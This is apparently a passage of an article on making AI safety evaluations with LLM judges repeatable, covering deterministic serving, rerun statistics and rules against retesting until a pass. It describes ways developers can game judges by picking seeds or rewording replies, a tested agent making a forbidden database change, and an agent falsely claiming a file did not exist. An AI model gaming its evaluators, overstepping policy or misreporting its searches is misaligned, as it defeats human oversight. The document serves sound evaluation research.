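| Dated snapshot, or hash of the model's weights | The provider points the name to a newer model |
| Judge prompt and grading criteria | Someone rewords the criteria after seeing the results |
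| Temperature, other sampling settings and seed | An unnoticed default makes the verdicts more random |
| Reasoning budget and output limit | The judge runs out of tokens before it gives a verdict |
| Output format, parser and rule for unreadable answers | The same output counts as a pass one day and a fail the next |
| Serving software and its version | An update changes a default or the order of calculations |
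| Type and number of chips, and number format | Different rounding changes close verdicts |
| Batch handling | Other users' requests change the rounding |

A record for one verdict could look like this (the values are invented):

```
item        question and saved reply, hash 7c1e...
evaluator   open-weight judge, weights hash 93ab...
prompt      safety-judge-v4, hash e05d...
sampling    temperature 0, seed 42
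limits      1,024 reasoning tokens, 200 answer tokens
output      fixed JSON format, parser 2.3, unreadable = fail
software    vLLM 0.28.0, batch-invariant mode on
hardware    one H100 GPU, bfloat16
raw output  {"verdict": "unsafe"}
verdict     fail
```

The raw output helps to locate a later change. If the output is the same but the verdict differs, the parser is responsible.

The record should show the settings that took effect, which may differ from the ones the tester requested. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, like its guide to Claude 4.7, warns that the model ignores any temperature set in a request.

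A tester also has to choose the settings before seeing any results. Suppose a judge passes an item with 40% of seeds. Each seed gives the same verdict every time, but a developer who tries five seeds has a 92% chance of finding one that passes. The developer can then publish a complete record of that run, and anyone who repeats it will get the same pass. Choosing among chips or software versions works the same way, although it changes fewer verdicts.

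### Deterministic serving and its cost

Most of these entries only require good record-keeping. Batch handling is harder because it requires batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however busy the server is.

One step they change is attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. With 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might divide the work into four parts of 250 when the server has idle cores, and into fewer parts when it is busy. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the parts instead. With parts of 256, the software always makes three full parts and one of 232, so the sums never change.

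vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, now have deterministic modes that use such kernels. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation describes its mode as a beta version and lists the models on which the developers have tested it. Both programs also accept a seed, so a judge can give repeatable verdicts at temperatures above 0. LMSYS did this in SGLang by calculating the random part of each choice from the seed. However, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that seeded outputs in SGLang's deterministic mode still changed when another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

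Xin and colleagues also measured the effect of server load by giving a Qwen model 1,319 maths problems at three load levels. With SGLang's normal settings, the text of 790 responses changed with the load, as did 33 final answers. In the deterministic mode, no text changed.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 55 cases picked because their safety label seemed likely to change. Under standard vLLM, 22 labels changed, while none changed in the batch-invariant mode. Such cases are rare. In a broader test, 0.51% of safety labels changed, but a review of 63 suspected changes found that only 17 were real changes in the chatbot's behaviour, which lowers the rate to 0.16%. Random sampling and an unpinned model version usually change far more verdicts, so a tester should deal with those before adopting deterministic kernels.

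Deterministic inference is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 with the lab's first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement. Researchers have since looked for faster methods. Xin and colleagues point out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the software switches between them depending on the batch, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. Their program, Detent, fixes the choice of kernel in advance. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps ordinary kernels and always runs them on batches of the same shape.

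| Method | Measured by | Time compared with normal serving |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Thinking Machines Lab | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| SGLang's deterministic mode in 2025 | LMSYS | 1.24 to 1.55 times |
| SGLang's deterministic mode in 2026 | Xin and colleagues | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Xin and colleagues | 2.83 to 10.3 times |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | *BlockLock* | more than 2 times |
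| Detent | Xin and colleagues | 1.01 to 1.22 times |
| Fixed batch shape | *BlockLock* | 1.05 to 1.07 times |

The tests used different models and workloads, and the figures for the two newest methods come from their inventors. Xin and colleagues found the widest gaps between Detent and the older modes on overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the deterministic modes could process them.

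Doubling the judge's running time matters little in a release test with a few hundred saved replies, but it matters more in a live filter, because users wait for the verdict. On a shared service, a request for deterministic output can also slow down other requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single such request cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%, since every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels. It proposes generating tokens at full speed, then recalculating them in a fixed order and redoing any that differ. *CoRun* (2026), which also fixes the batch shape, processed 15% to 324% more than batch-invariant kernels in the same time.

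### Gaps in the deterministic modes

Switching on a deterministic mode does not guarantee identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of each program's deterministic mode, with different attention kernels. They checked whether the model's logits stayed identical when they changed the batch, how the software split long prompts, whether it read a passage as input or generated it, and whether it reused stored calculations from an earlier request.

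On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. The fourth, in SGLang, matched every time the batch changed, but in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading a passage and generating it. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had some mismatches in every type of comparison. When only the batch changed, between 65% and 86% of Gemma's logits matched. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, so these mismatches suggest that testers should take that list seriously.

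Reusing stored calculations matters particularly for judges because calls to a judge usually begin with the same long safety policy, which a server can process once to save time. When Qin and colleagues tested this reuse on Gemma, the deterministic modes matched in 9 to 13 of 14 comparisons. Most mismatches in logits are too small to change a verdict, but a tester who needs exact repeatability should rerun the judge under different loads, and with and without stored calculations.

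Even a mode that works perfectly gives identical results only on the same setup. Xin and colleagues note that results from Detent can differ if the operator uses a different number of GPUs or changes the values that Detent fixed. A server upgrade can therefore change borderline verdicts, so the tester would need to check the judge again afterward.

### Self-hosted judges and commercial services

A tester who runs an open model can keep the same weights and software for years. A commercial provider controls both, so its customers can pin only what it allows.

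The model's name is the easiest part of the evaluator to pin. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the model behind a full ID stays the same for as long as the ID exists. This does not apply to convenience aliases, such as the "-latest" names Anthropic has offered, which automatically move to the newest snapshot. IDs since Claude 4.6 contain no date, so a name without a date isn't necessarily an alias.

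A fixed model can still run on changing software. Anthropic's server faults in 2025 altered outputs from models that had not changed, and the verdicts of Ayyagari's judges changed while the reported version stayed the same. Customers are also losing control of sampling. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default, so a tester who uses either as a judge has to measure the variation instead of reducing it.

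Providers also retire old versions. OpenAI will shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on January 14, 2027, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the two judges whose flip rates Yagubyan compared at different temperatures. After that, hardly anyone will be able to repeat the experiment with the same judges, although OpenAI says it may sell some developers continued access to retired models. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the shutdown, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six.

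A retirement can affect more than the judge model. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the closing date for its hosted evaluation tool, the tool's graders and the prompts customers had stored on its servers. Fine-tuned models, which could include a company's own safety classifier, shut down when their base model does.

OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to the old and new models before they switch. For an evaluator, this means grading the same saved replies with both models while the old one is still available, because the comparison can't be made afterward. If the old model passed 92% of the replies and the new one passes 95%, a system could go from failing to passing a 94% threshold without becoming any safer. An operator who finds such a difference can move the threshold or regrade earlier systems.

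### Noticing that the evaluator has changed

A tester can watch for unannounced changes by regrading a fixed set of saved questions and replies whose usual verdicts are known. The tester does this before each important test, or every day for a live filter.

Any difference in a fully deterministic evaluator's output shows that something has changed. When the evaluator is noisy, the best warning of a change comes from items that have always received the same verdict. If the test set contains 180 such items and a new model version changes the verdict on 2% of items like these, the chance that at least one of the 180 changes is 1 − 0.98^180, or 97%. With only 50 items, the chance is 64%.

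One changed verdict may still be random. If each of the 180 items has a 0.1% chance of changing at random, about one check in six will show at least one change. To find out whether a change was random, the tester can rerun the item several times. Most reruns will return the old verdict if it was, but they will probably keep returning the new one if the evaluator was updated.

Clear items won't reveal a judge that has become slightly more lenient, so the set also needs borderline items. Single verdicts on these items mean little, but their overall pass rate can reveal the change. Suppose 20 items each pass half the time and the tester grades each one ten times. The overall pass rate then has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such checks has a standard deviation of 5 points. A rise from 50% to 65% is therefore unlikely to be random.

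### Checking which model ran

An outsider may also want proof that a developer used the declared evaluator. If the evaluator is open and deterministic, the outsider can rerun it on the saved replies and check that the outputs match exactly. A sample is enough to catch widespread changes. If a developer had altered 5% of the verdicts, rerunning 60 randomly chosen records would expose at least one altered verdict about 95% of the time.

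This requires the same weights, software, settings and normally the same type of chip. Xin and colleagues mention several ways to loosen the chip requirement or cope with rounding differences. Hawkeye replays a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. TOPLOC and DiFR are designed to verify a model's output even when its calculations can't be repeated exactly.

None of this helps much if the provider keeps the weights secret. An outsider can send reference items to the same service and check whether the verdicts resemble the published ones, but a similar model could pass that check. The check also wouldn't reveal whether the developer had graded other sets of replies and left them out.

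### A repeatable evaluator repeats its mistakes

The main objection to pinning is that it makes an evaluator consistent without making it right. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), for example, an AI judge decided whether AI agents had correctly handled 2,160 simulated customer requests to an airline and a shop. When it graded the same conversation twice, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time.

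In 11 of the conversations that people also reviewed, the agent had changed the database when the company's policy forbade it. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request even though it wasn't eligible for cancellation. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these 11 conversations, depending on how much information it had, and giving it the policy did not help. A stronger judge passed six without the policy and none with it, but with the policy it also failed most of the conversations that the agents had handled correctly.

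Rerunning this judge, or pinning it perfectly, would leave nearly all of those false passes in place. Its verdicts agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which checks the final state of the database, in only 56.2% of all conversations. High repeatability can give a false impression of accuracy if a report doesn't compare the verdicts with human labels.

Pinning the evaluator also leaves room for repeated attempts through rewording, because it makes the verdict repeatable only for identical text. Suppose a judge always fails a certain reply, but each small rewording has an independent 5% chance of passing. Twenty rewordings then give a 64% chance of at least one pass. The real chance would usually be lower, because similar versions tend to get the same verdict.

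Once a developer finds a wording that passes a deterministic judge, it will pass every time, whereas a noisy judge might fail the same wording when an outsider checks it.

### Storing verdicts

An operator who can't make the evaluator deterministic can store each verdict and reuse it whenever the same text appears again. The software calculates a hash of the text and looks it up before calling the evaluator. The hash should also cover the evaluator's version and prompt, or the operator will keep reusing old verdicts after an update.

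Reusing stored verdicts stops people from gaining anything by resubmitting identical text. In the earlier 200-item example, keeping the best of five runs raised the chance of passing from 24% to 75%. If all five runs grade the same saved replies with stored verdicts, the chance stays at 24%. But if the tested system writes new replies for each run, nearly all the hashes will be new, so the judge will grade almost everything again.

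One extra space also produces a new hash. An operator can ignore spacing and capitalization when computing the hash, but a reworded sentence will still count as a new item. Storing verdicts makes the first random result permanent. An unsafe reply with a 10% chance of passing will either fail every time or pass every time, and passing every time is worse than an occasional false pass if many users can reuse the same text. Operators therefore need a way to correct stored verdicts after a complaint or a human review.

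### Openness or unpredictability

Publishing the evaluator lets outsiders reproduce its verdicts and look for errors. It also lets a developer practise on a private copy as many times as its budget allows, without anyone counting the attempts. Limits on submissions to the official test don't restrict this private practice.

The test items can stay secret even when the evaluator is public. A developer can then learn what the evaluator tends to accept, but can't adjust the system to the particular questions. To keep the results checkable, the tester can publish a hash of the items beforehand and release the items afterwards, so that anyone can verify that nobody swapped them. A released set can't be reused, so somebody has to write a new one.

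Testers can also deliberately randomize which judge grades each submission. Suppose a tester picks one of three judges at random each time, and a developer has found a reply that only one of them wrongly passes. The reply has a one in three chance of passing, but if the developer can resubmit and get a new random pick, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 87%. Random selection therefore helps only when attempts are limited. The tester can pick the judge after the developer has handed over the final version, then record the choice so that others can repeat the grading.

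For a release test, a public evaluator with secret items seems better, because outsiders can eventually check everything. A live filter can't use secret items, because users write the requests. Its operator therefore has more reason to keep the exact model and cutoff private, even though this makes outside checks harder.

### Rules instead of an AI judge

Some safety questions can be answered without a language model. Im compared the AI judge with a simple rule that checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes and always gives the same answer. But it takes the expected outcome from the benchmark's answer key, and a company serving real customers usually has no such key. It would also pass an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation, as long as the task called for some change.

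*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) applies fixed rules to the evidence behind an agent's answer. The software records what the agent searched for, opened and cited. It then checks, for example, whether the agent opened a file it had no permission to see, used a document from after the date in question, or claimed something didn't exist without looking in the right places. Grading the same record twice always gives the same score.

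In one test, an agent had to say whether someone had created a certain page in a company's internal files. The agent replied that the page did not exist, but it did, and the agent had never opened it. Two AI judges gave the reply 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1 for its convincing explanation. GroundEval gave the answer 0 and the search 0.273. The overall score was 0.19 because the search counts for 70% of the score on this type of question. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the judges were given only the question and the reply. The result supports keeping a record of the agent's actions at least as much as it supports using fixed rules.

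Flynt deliberately leaves out style, persuasion and anything else that depends on opinion. GroundEval could establish that an agent opened a confidential file, but not whether a chatbot's answer about cleaning products contains dangerous detail. It also misses information that reached the agent outside the recorded actions, and a person has to review the rules for each task. Rules can be consistently wrong too, as Garak's default rules were in the "Misleading" category. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, found that a system under test can fool rule-based checks as well as AI judges.

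Rules are therefore most useful for facts that a computer can record independently of the tested system, such as whether a payment went through or a file was deleted. A developer can't change the verdict by rewording a reply or rerunning the check. Deciding whether text is harmful requires a judgement about its meaning, so most testers will still need an AI evaluator or a person for that.

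## How many runs are needed, and how should they be combined?

Averaging about five runs is enough for many tests with hundreds of items, but a stable verdict on one borderline item can take dozens of runs. The average should include every run. Averaging reduces random error but not bias.

### More items or more runs

A test score depends partly on which questions the tester happened to choose and partly on which verdicts the judge happened to return. If a tester grades N items R times each, the variance of the average score is:

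variance = B/N + W/(N × R)

B, the between-item variance, measures how much the items' chances of passing differ. W, the within-item variance, is the average of p(1 − p) over the items, or half the flip rate. More runs shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both.

If a rule requires a system to pass 95% of a particular set of 200 items, only the variation between runs matters, because the items are fixed. If the tester wants to know how the system would do on similar questions, the variation between items matters too. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider range of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

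In the earlier 200-item example, 180 items always pass and 20 pass 40% of the time, so the variance between items (B) is 0.0324 and the average variance between runs of the same item (W) is 0.024. As a measure of these 200 items alone, the pass rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points with one run and 0.5 with five. As an estimate for similar questions, its standard error falls only from 1.7 points to 1.4, and no number of runs can bring it below about 1.3.

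Comparing two systems on the same questions removes much of the variation between questions, since a hard question tends to lower both scores. Wang (2025) reports in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, on a programming test with 164 questions, two models' scores typically have to differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable when treated as separate results. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

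*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends collecting repeated answers, but advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance. Wang points out that lowering the temperature can change the expected score, whereas averaging does not.

If the tested system writes a new reply for each run, W includes variation in both the replies and the judge's verdicts. A tester limited to ten verdicts per question therefore usually learns more by grading ten new replies once each than by grading one reply ten times.

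The formula leaves out the choice of judge and prompt, whose effect doesn't shrink as the tester adds items. A confidence interval that ignores this choice becomes narrower with more items, but also more likely to miss the true value. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, Messing estimates that using three judges and three prompts, with no repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of one judge and one prompt. Using three judges with five prompts and eight repeats would raise the cost to 120 times that of one judge and one prompt, but cut the standard error by only about 5% more. A panel of judges can still agree on a wrong verdict.

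### Rules for combining full runs

The 200-item gate requires 190 passes, so the system with an expected score of 188 should fail. Suppose a second system has the same 180 certain passes, but each of its 20 uncertain items passes 55% of the time. Its expected score is 191, so it should pass.

| Rule | Chance that the 188-point system passes | Chance that the 191-point system passes |
|---|---|---|
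| One run | 24% | 75% |
| Best of five runs | 75% | 99.9% |
| Three passes out of three runs | 1.5% | 42% |
| Majority of five runs | 10% | 90% |
| Majority vote on each item, five verdicts | 7% | 86% |
| Mean of five runs | 3% | 87% |
| Mean of 20 runs | under 0.1% | 98% |

The mean of five runs, the minimum number Ayyagari recommends, separates the two systems well. It is better than a majority vote of five runs at stopping the weaker system because it accounts for how far each run falls short, while a majority vote treats a run with 189 passes the same as one with 182.

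Requiring three passes out of three stops the weaker system even more reliably, but it also rejects the better one 58% of the time. The rule gets stricter as more passes are required. At ten out of ten, the 191-point system would pass only about 6% of the time.

Taking a majority vote on each item exaggerates small differences. With enough votes, an item that passes 55% of the time will almost always pass the vote, and one that passes 45% of the time will almost always fail. If two systems always pass 180 items, and one passes each of another 20 items 55% of the time while the other passes them 45% of the time, majority voting would score them 200 and 180, although their average scores are only two points apart.

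An any-fail rule, under which one failing verdict fails the item, has the opposite problem. With three verdicts per item, an item that passes a single verdict 55% of the time would pass all three only 17% of the time. The 191-point system's expected score would fall to 183, and the system would pass the gate less than once in 1,000 tests. A tester who adopts this rule therefore has to reconsider the threshold too.

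Any-fail rules make more sense when each run produces a new reply and a single dangerous reply would be unacceptable. The chatbot in the earlier example gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of five. Even with a perfect judge, a majority vote over five conversations would clear it 94% of the time, while an any-fail rule over ten conversations would catch it 89% of the time. But if the judge has a 2% false-alarm rate, the same any-fail rule would fail a harmless chatbot 18% of the time, so a person should check the failures.

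### Several checks on one reply

The operator of a live filter can run n checks on each reply and release it only if at least k approve. If each check independently approves the reply with probability a, the chance of release is:

P(at least k approvals) = Σ C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checks out of n.

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) tested this design on a customer service chatbot that was given a password and told not to reveal it. One attack prompt got the password in 11 of 50 replies. A single AI check approved 18.4% of the unsafe replies and 95.3% of the safe ones. Watts and Sokol then ran six checks on every reply and had the chatbot write a new one whenever too few checks approved it.

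Of the 1,000 replies that the system eventually approved, 3.2% were unsafe, compared with a predicted 2.2%. Watts and Sokol describe the rule as four approvals out of six, but their prediction matches the formula for three out of six. The formula for four out of six would give about 0.4%.

The prediction was too low because it gave every unsafe reply the same chance of approval. Of the chatbot's 168 unsafe replies, 32 (19%) got through. If each unsafe reply had an 18.4% chance of approval per check, the three-out-of-six formula would give only 8%. If checks instead never approved half of the unsafe replies and approved each of the others 36.8% of the time, the average would still be 18.4%, but 19% of unsafe replies would get through. Six checks are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because a reply that misleads one check is more likely to mislead the next.

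Watts and Sokol also made a second prediction, using a separate approval rate for each sampled reply, and got 4.2%, which was slightly too high. The two methods differ much more when the target is very low. Letting through only one unsafe reply in a trillion would cost an estimated 41 times as much as running an unchecked chatbot by the first method, and about 160 times as much by the second.

An operator can save money by running the checks one at a time and stopping once the outcome is certain. If a reply needs four approvals out of six, the operator can stop after three rejections. Stopping early doesn't change any decision, because the operator fixed the number of checks and the rule in advance.

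### How many runs one item needs

Yagubyan took each judge's 50 verdicts on each of 29 comparisons and measured how often the majority in a smaller sample matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time.

| Comparisons | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable ones | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable ones | 15 | more than 50 |

The paper's abstract mentions 15 runs for unstable comparisons but omits that this gives only a 90% match. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that disagree with the majority, and a comparison counts as unstable here if its flip rate is at least 10%. An item with seven passes and three fails has a flip rate of 30% by this definition, compared with 47% by the pairwise definition used earlier.

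An item needs more runs the closer its pass rate is to 50%. For a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict the judge gives more often, an item that passes 70% of the time needs about 15 runs, one that passes 60% of the time needs about 65, and one that passes 55% of the time needs about 270. No number of runs can settle an item that passes exactly half the time, so a person should review it or the report should label it uncertain.

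For important decisions such as a model release, Yagubyan recommends 50 runs, at least two judges from different companies, and an "uncertain" label for items with a flip rate above 20%. That may be more than most safety tests need, because the study used pairs of good answers that were hard to separate and ran its main experiment at temperature 1. In a test with many clear-cut items, a tester could grade every item five or ten times, then add runs only for items with split verdicts.

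The tester should add runs to items with split verdicts, whether they are currently passing or failing, and should keep all the earlier verdicts. Adding runs only to failed items would bring back the bias of selective retries.

### Leaving a margin for error

An average of 191 over five runs doesn't prove that a system's expected score is at least 190. A stricter gate requires the lower confidence bound to reach the threshold. For a one-sided 95% bound on a fixed test set, the tester calculates:

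lower bound = average score − 1.645 × standard error

If the 20 uncertain items pass 55% of the time, the standard error of a five-run average is √(20 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 5), or about 1.0 item. The lower bound is 191 − 1.6 = 189.4, so the system doesn't pass yet.

With five runs, this rule would pass the 188-point system less than 0.1% of the time, but it would pass the 191-point system only about 24% of the time. The 191-point system would need 31 runs for an 80% chance of passing. A system with an expected score of 192 would need about eight, because the required number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the expected score and the threshold.

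Requiring the lower bound to reach the threshold also gives developers a reason to use a more consistent judge or more runs, because a noisier judge makes passing harder. If only the average or a single score counts, noise can help a weak system pass. A rule that failed systems only when the evidence showed them to be below the threshold would reward developers for using noisy judges and few runs, since a short, noisy test could rarely show that.

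It takes much more evidence to show that a system would pass more than 95% of similar questions. With one run on 200 randomly chosen questions, the system must pass at least 196 to give the tester 95% confidence. The 191-point system would pass 95.5% on average, and at that observed rate the tester needs about 4,650 questions with one run each. Even unlimited reruns would only reduce this to about 1,970 questions.

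### Adding runs until the result is clear

An ordinary confidence bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the result after every run and stops at the first success gets several chances to be wrong. A standard two-sided test with a 5% error rate produces a false positive about 14% of the time if the tester checks the result after each of five equal batches of data.

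Sequential tests let the tester check the results as often as necessary without pushing the error rate above a chosen limit. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains one type as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system is better than the threshold. If it isn't, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a system to at most 5%, the tester passes it only if the money reaches 20 units.

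For the 200-item gate, the gambler could stake 10% of the money on each verdict on the 20 uncertain items. A pass multiplies the money by 1.1 and a fail multiplies it by 0.9. The results of one run would be:

| Passes among the 20 uncertain items | The gambler's money changes by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 1.11 |
| 12 | 1.35 |

The 191-point system averages 11 passes per run, so the gambler would typically need about 30 runs to reach 20 units. That is close to the fixed plan's 31, but this test can stop early after a few good runs. A system with an expected score of 190 or less has at most a 5% chance of passing, even if its developer keeps running the test indefinitely.

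The guarantee holds only if the tester counts every verdict and the system doesn't change. *CELEUS* (2026), which uses the same stopping rule to evaluate language models, assumes that the model is fixed before the tester draws the questions. A developer who makes ten useless changes and starts a new test after each one could have up to a 40% chance of at least one false pass. A server fault that temporarily made the judge more lenient would also break the guarantee.

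*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses bets of this kind to decide when a model has repeated an answer often enough to stop asking. The method limits the chance of certifying an answer that isn't the model's most likely one. It can't guarantee that the most likely answer is correct, so researchers have to check that separately.

### More runs of a biased judge

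*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that repeated verdicts can be precise but wrong. In the study, 12 AI judges scored 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000, at least three times each. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

A single score was reliable by the study's standard for nine of the 12 judges, and the other three needed two. But the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below. Averaging more runs would give a more precise estimate of each judge's harshness or leniency but wouldn't correct it.

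A judge's harshness could decide whether a student passes. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays, going by their human scores. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to estimate that judge's harshness and adjust its scores. The share of essays wrongly failed fell to 10%, but the share wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. In a safety test, that increase in wrong passes could be unacceptable even though total errors fell by more than half.

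The human scores are an imperfect standard because they came from websites that correct practice essays. For the English essays, Sunkavalli had scores from two trained raters. On three of the four sets, even the best judge's error was larger than the difference between the two raters' scores.

An adjustment for bias can also become outdated. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score of the same Brazilian essays by 133 points, so a tester has to measure the bias again after each update.

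### Correcting for known error rates

If the tester knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978 can correct the total. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless replies that it clears. The flagged replies include real detections and false alarms:

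observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 6% of replies. The corrected rate is 0.03/0.77, or 3.9%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 39 would be harmful, and the judge would flag 31 of them along with 29 harmless ones.

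The correction could move this system from failing a 5% limit to passing it, so the tester needs accurate error rates. If the specificity were 0.98 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate would be 5.1%, and if it were 0.95, the corrected rate would be 1.3%.

Testers estimate the two rates by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends making this comparison on a representative sample whenever a test uses automated scoring (*Best Practice*, 2026). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. If the tester in the example had graded 1,000 replies and estimated the error rates from 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones, the interval would run from 0% to about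 8%, so the test wouldn't show whether the system met the 5% limit.

When harmful replies are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so the tester should label many more harmless replies than harmful ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of peer review, where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. It made three errors in 94 pairs, which gives an estimated specificity of 0.968 but is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%. The researchers applied the correction to 65,704 pairs and warn that it assumes the same error rates for all of them.

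The formula fails if the judge is no better than guessing, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1 and the denominator is zero. When the sum is just above 1, small errors in the estimates cause large changes in the result. The formula can also give a negative rate, which is impossible. If the judge in the example flagged only 2% of replies, the corrected rate would be −1.3%, which suggests either chance variation or error rates that don't apply to this test.

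A judge's error rates measured on one model's replies may not hold for another model's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind.

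The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 there, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's answers, and guessing would give 1. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, too wide to be useful. Another method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler advises testers to publish the judge's error rates for each model, and to make weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between models.

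The tester also has to measure the error rates using the same rule for combining runs as in the real test. If the errors of the judge in the example were independent across runs, flagging a reply whenever any of three verdicts was "harmful" would raise sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.99 and lower specificity from 0.97 to 0.91. Using the single-run rates to correct the combined results would give the wrong correction.

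## What rules would stop people from rerunning a test until it passes?

The most effective rule is to fix the number of runs before a test starts and count all of them in the result. Drug manufacturing already has rules like this, because some drugmakers retested failed batches until a sample passed. AI evaluators need a somewhat different version, since rerunning one costs very little and a chance failure usually has no identifiable cause.

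### How drug regulators dealt with the problem

A drugmaker tests samples from every batch before selling it. If the active ingredient must be between 90% and 110% of the labelled amount, a result of 89% is "out of specification". Either the batch is bad or something went wrong in the laboratory.

In 1992, the US government sued the drugmaker Barr Laboratories, partly over how it handled failing test results. When Barr's laboratory couldn't explain a failure, two more analysts tested the same sample. Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits. With a lower limit of 90, for example, results of 89, 91 and 91 would have been good enough. In February 1993, the US District Court for the District of New Jersey rejected this rule in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, and said that the right number of retests depends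 on the history of the product and the batch. A government inspector had testified that five passes out of six couldn't outweigh an unexplained failure, but that seven out of eight possibly could.

The government wanted any batch with a single unexplained test failure to be rejected. The court called this extreme, because one failing tablet in a million would be enough to reject a batch. It allowed companies to retest once an investigation was under way, but they had to decide in advance when to stop and reject the batch if the results were still unsatisfactory.

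The court ordered Barr to recall 12 of the 15 batches in dispute. One was a batch of aspirin with codeine in which one of the first ten tablets tested had only 64.8% of the labelled codeine. Barr tested 50 more tablets, all of which passed, and sold the batch. The court ordered this recall because nothing suggested that the first ten tablets were unrepresentative. It let Barr keep a batch of another drug on the market because Barr had documented the analyst's suspected mistakes and repeated the tests with the correct standards.

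The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls rerunning a test until it passes "testing into compliance". Its guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), tells companies to set a maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and not to change it in response to the results. If the laboratory finds no error in the first test, passing retests don't cancel the failure, and whoever decides whether to release the batch must see every result. The company may still release the batch in a case like the FDA's example, where the first result is 89.5%, seven retests fall between 98.8% and 99.1%, and a full investigation finds no other sign of trouble.

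The guidance is not binding, but the manufacturing regulations behind it are. A drug made in breach of them is legally "adulterated", so the government doesn't have to prove that the pills themselves were faulty.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In both drug tests and AI evaluations, the measurement varies, the limit is fixed, and the company that wants a pass often runs the test. But a drug analyst who gets a strange result can look for a cause, such as a spilled sample or a badly diluted solution. If an AI judge picks its tokens at random, a failed run may have no cause beyond chance. Requiring a cause for every retest would then rule out nearly all retests, including those of systems that deserve to pass.

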